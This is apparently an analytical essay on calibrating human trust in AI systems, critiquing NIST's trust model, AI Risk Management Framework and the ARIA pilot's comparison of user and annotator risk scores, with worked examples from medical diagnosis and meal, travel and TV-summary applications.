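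The draft contains material that supports calibrated trust. Stanton and Jensen write that people who trust too much "will be taken advantage of", and they cite game theory research in favour of conditional trust, a strategy of distinguishing trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones. They also describe how distrust makes people consider alternatives. None of this appears in the equations, where no value of *T* counts as too high.

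### Separating belief from fact

The formula for perceived technical trustworthiness (PTT) cannot express over-trust, because its only value for each characteristic is the measured one, *m*. The following extension, which is not in the draft, adds a second value, *b*, for what the user believes. Calculating PTT with *b* gives the user's actual judgement, and calculating it with *m* gives the judgement of a correctly informed user. The difference between them is:

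*gap = [p₁(b₁ − m₁) + p₂(b₂ − m₂) + … + p₉(b₉ − m₉)] ÷ r*

A positive gap means over-trust and a negative gap means under-trust.

In the draft's medical example, the diagnostic system scores 85% for safety, which has a pertinence of 10 ÷ 65, or 0.154. If the doctor believes safety is 100% and is right about everything else, the gap at the example's risk of 10 is 0.154 × 0.15 ÷ 10, or 0.0023. At a risk of 2, the gap would be five times as large, 0.0115. In both cases the mistake adds about 3.1% to her PTT, because dividing by risk shrinks the total and the error by the same factor.

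The absolute gap therefore shrinks as the stakes rise, although the harm from the mistake may well grow. If a hospital first retrained the staff with the largest gaps, it could be choosing those who face the least danger. It would do better to measure the gap before dividing by risk, which gives 2.3 percentage points here whatever the risk, and to consider the possible harm separately.

Users can misjudge both the system and the risk. If the doctor rated the risk 5 when it was really 10, the error in her PTT would be about 32 times as large as the error from her false belief about safety. Knowing all the test results would therefore not be enough to calibrate her trust.

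Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the doctor overestimates safety by 15 percentage points and underestimates explainability by the same amount. She gives both the same importance, so the gap is zero. But she may still skip a safety check she needs and ignore an explanation that would have helped her. Adding the absolute sizes of the errors would reveal the problem.

The extension keeps the model's other weaknesses. It assumes the formula gives the right amount of trust for a correctly informed user, which is hard to accept when a perfect system in critical care scores only 0.1. It is more useful for showing that evaluators need to collect users' beliefs and test results about the same qualities on the same scale.

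### What the Framework asks organisations to do

In the Framework, NIST warns that people may assume that AI systems "work – and work well – in all settings". In an appendix on human-AI interaction, it adds that people interpret a system's output and explanations differently, depending on their preferences, traits and skills. In some perceptual tasks, a person and an AI system together can make more biased decisions than either would alone. NIST also thinks organisations can get better results from such teams if they take these differences into account.

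The Framework's four functions include tasks that address these concerns. Under Map, organisations document what users expect, the limits of the system's knowledge, and how people will use and oversee its output. They also assess their processes for operators' "proficiency with AI system performance and trustworthiness". Under Govern, they define who does what when people and AI systems work together. Under Measure, they give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and include that feedback in their evaluation metrics. Manage covers monitoring after deployment, including ways to override the system.

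A hospital that followed these items might record that nobody had tested its diagnostic system on children. It would decide which doctors could override the system, train them on its known errors and check that the training worked. Once the system was in use, the hospital would collect complaints from doctors and patients and use them to improve its tests.

These steps would probably improve calibration, but measuring trust against performance is not among the items. The item on proficiency comes closest. To meet it, the hospital could check the doctors' beliefs by asking each doctor how often the system misses a disease and comparing the answers with test results. But it could also meet the item with just a course on how to operate the software.

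NIST suggests in the appendix that data on how often and why people overrule AI systems "may be useful to collect and analyze". Such data would show reliance, which is easier to observe than trust, but the frequency alone could mislead. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in 100 diagnoses and a doctor overrules it 10 times. Her reliance looks well judged, yet she may have rejected 10 correct diagnoses and accepted all 10 wrong ones. The hospital would need to find out which diagnoses were right.

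Elsewhere in the Framework, NIST seems to expect better information to increase trust. It writes that transparency "increases confidence in the AI system" by promoting understanding, and it assumes that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output. NIST accepts that a transparent system may be inaccurate, but it does not mention that clear information about a poor system should reduce confidence.

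NIST deals with miscalibration more directly in its Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to the Framework. One of the Profile's 12 risks, "Human-AI Configuration", includes over-reliance and automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. It also includes aversion to algorithms, so it covers both too much trust and too little.

Oversight can also make a user's trust matter less. Stanton and Jensen borrow the phrase "economizing on trust" from Gambetta, who used it for contracts and rules that let people worry less about trust. A second doctor's check, for example, limits the damage from the first doctor's over-trust in an AI system, though less so if the second doctor over-trusts it too. According to research that Stanton and Jensen cite, rules can even create distrust, because people may infer that the other party would behave badly without them.

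### Users' perceptions in the ARIA pilot

NIST's evaluation research goes further than the Framework. The ARIA programme aims to improve the quality of risk and impact assessments, according to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which Jensen co-authored, reports that five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot.

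The pilot tested applications in three ways. Model testing used fixed prompts, red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, and field testers used the applications as they might in ordinary life. The tasks were planning a trip, planning a meal, and learning about a television series without spoilers. These tasks stood in for more serious risks. A spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

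In the full report, NIST (2025) counts 508 dialogues reviewed by seven annotators. Field testers chatted with an application until they felt they had the information they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. They rated the information on seven-point scales, such as from inaccurate to accurate. They also said how far they agreed with "I trust the application" and "I can rely on the application", and how likely they were to cook the meal, take the trip or watch the show. The questionnaire therefore asked separately about perceived trustworthiness, trust and intended reliance. NIST developed the items using findings from its earlier study of trust scales.

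NIST published example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which Jensen co-wrote, describes the scoring method and reports that the scores draw on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions.

The first two columns of figures below are the published field-testing scores. The other two are recalculations from the published scores for individual items.

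| Application | Annotators | Users | Users, using the mean | Annotators, without "low-value information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.34 |
| TV summaries | 3.58 | 5.00 | 3.33 | 2.95 |
| Meal planner | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.46 | 2.92 |

In the published scores, users saw less risk than annotators in the travel and meal planners, which looks like over-trust, and more risk in the television application, which looks like under-trust. However, Greenberg and colleagues use the median for users in field testing, while the annotators' scores match the mean. Using the mean for both lowers the television users' score to 3.33, below the annotators' 3.58, and the apparent under-trust disappears.

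The two groups also answered different questions. Annotators judged how much low-value information each application gave, and this item received by far their highest scores, about 7.4 for all three applications. The users' scores include no equivalent item. If this item is excluded and means are used for both groups, the annotators' and users' scores for the travel planner are almost identical.

The most comparable individual items are those about broken rules. For the television application, the annotators' score for rule violations was 3.26. The users' score was 0, which implies that at least half of them strongly disagreed that the application had revealed spoilers. This is better evidence of over-trust than the overall scores, which suggest the opposite. Users could easily have missed violations, because someone who has not seen a series may not recognise a spoiler. But annotators also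 counted withholding permitted information as a violation, which the users' questionnaire did not cover.

Annotators' judgements may not be correct either. In the main set of risk annotations, they could not tell whether an application had broken its rules in 111 of 741 judgements. There were only 19 field testers and no estimate of uncertainty, so some of the differences could also be due to chance.

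### Why averaging hides miscalibration

Greenberg and colleagues average the annotators' and users' scores within each kind of test, then take the worst of the three results as the application's overall score. Calibration depends on the difference between the two groups' scores, and averaging hides it. If annotators scored an application 8 and users scored it 2, the average would be 5, the same as if both had scored it 5. In the first case, users may be missing serious faults, and their favourable scores lower the reported risk.

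Because the overall score is the worst result, a good result in one kind of test cannot make up for a bad one in another. The overall score can also leave out users' perceptions. The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes from model testing, for which the researchers collected no user perceptions. Users in field testing gave it only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the application may have struggled with automated prompts, or that the prompts may not have reflected how people really plan meals. Several prompts concerned nut allergies, coeliac disease and other dietary needs, where a missed problem could make someone ill.

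The published scores leave out testers' answers about trust, reliance and future behaviour. That makes sense for a score of validity and reliability, since trusting an application does not make it work better, but those answers matter most for calibration. An evaluator could compare each tester's trust with the annotators' findings on the same dialogue, and check whether testers who trusted the application were more likely to say they would follow its advice after it had made a mistake.

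NIST plans to align the annotators' items with the users' when it designs future evaluations, which would make such comparisons easier. In the pilot, it didn't match items to the quality it wanted to measure until after testing. It also intends to explore giving items different weights. This is similar to pertinence in the trust model, except that in the model each user sets the weights.

### NIST's evaluation methods in 2026

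NIST published Jensen's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* on 18 September 2026. It sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation so that other organisations can plan their own.

A month earlier, NIST had released a draft of a more general method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives and designs an assessment in four stages. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The abstract does not mention users' trust or perceptions, but the method is meant to be adaptable, and an organisation could choose calibration as one of its concepts. It could have users estimate how often a system would be right on a set of tasks, then score the system on the same tasks.

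In the announcement, NIST recommends thorough assessment as a way to "build trust and encourage adoption". Stanton and Jensen hoped research on trust would do much the same. But if an assessment finds a system is worse than its users think, reporting the result honestly should make them trust it less.
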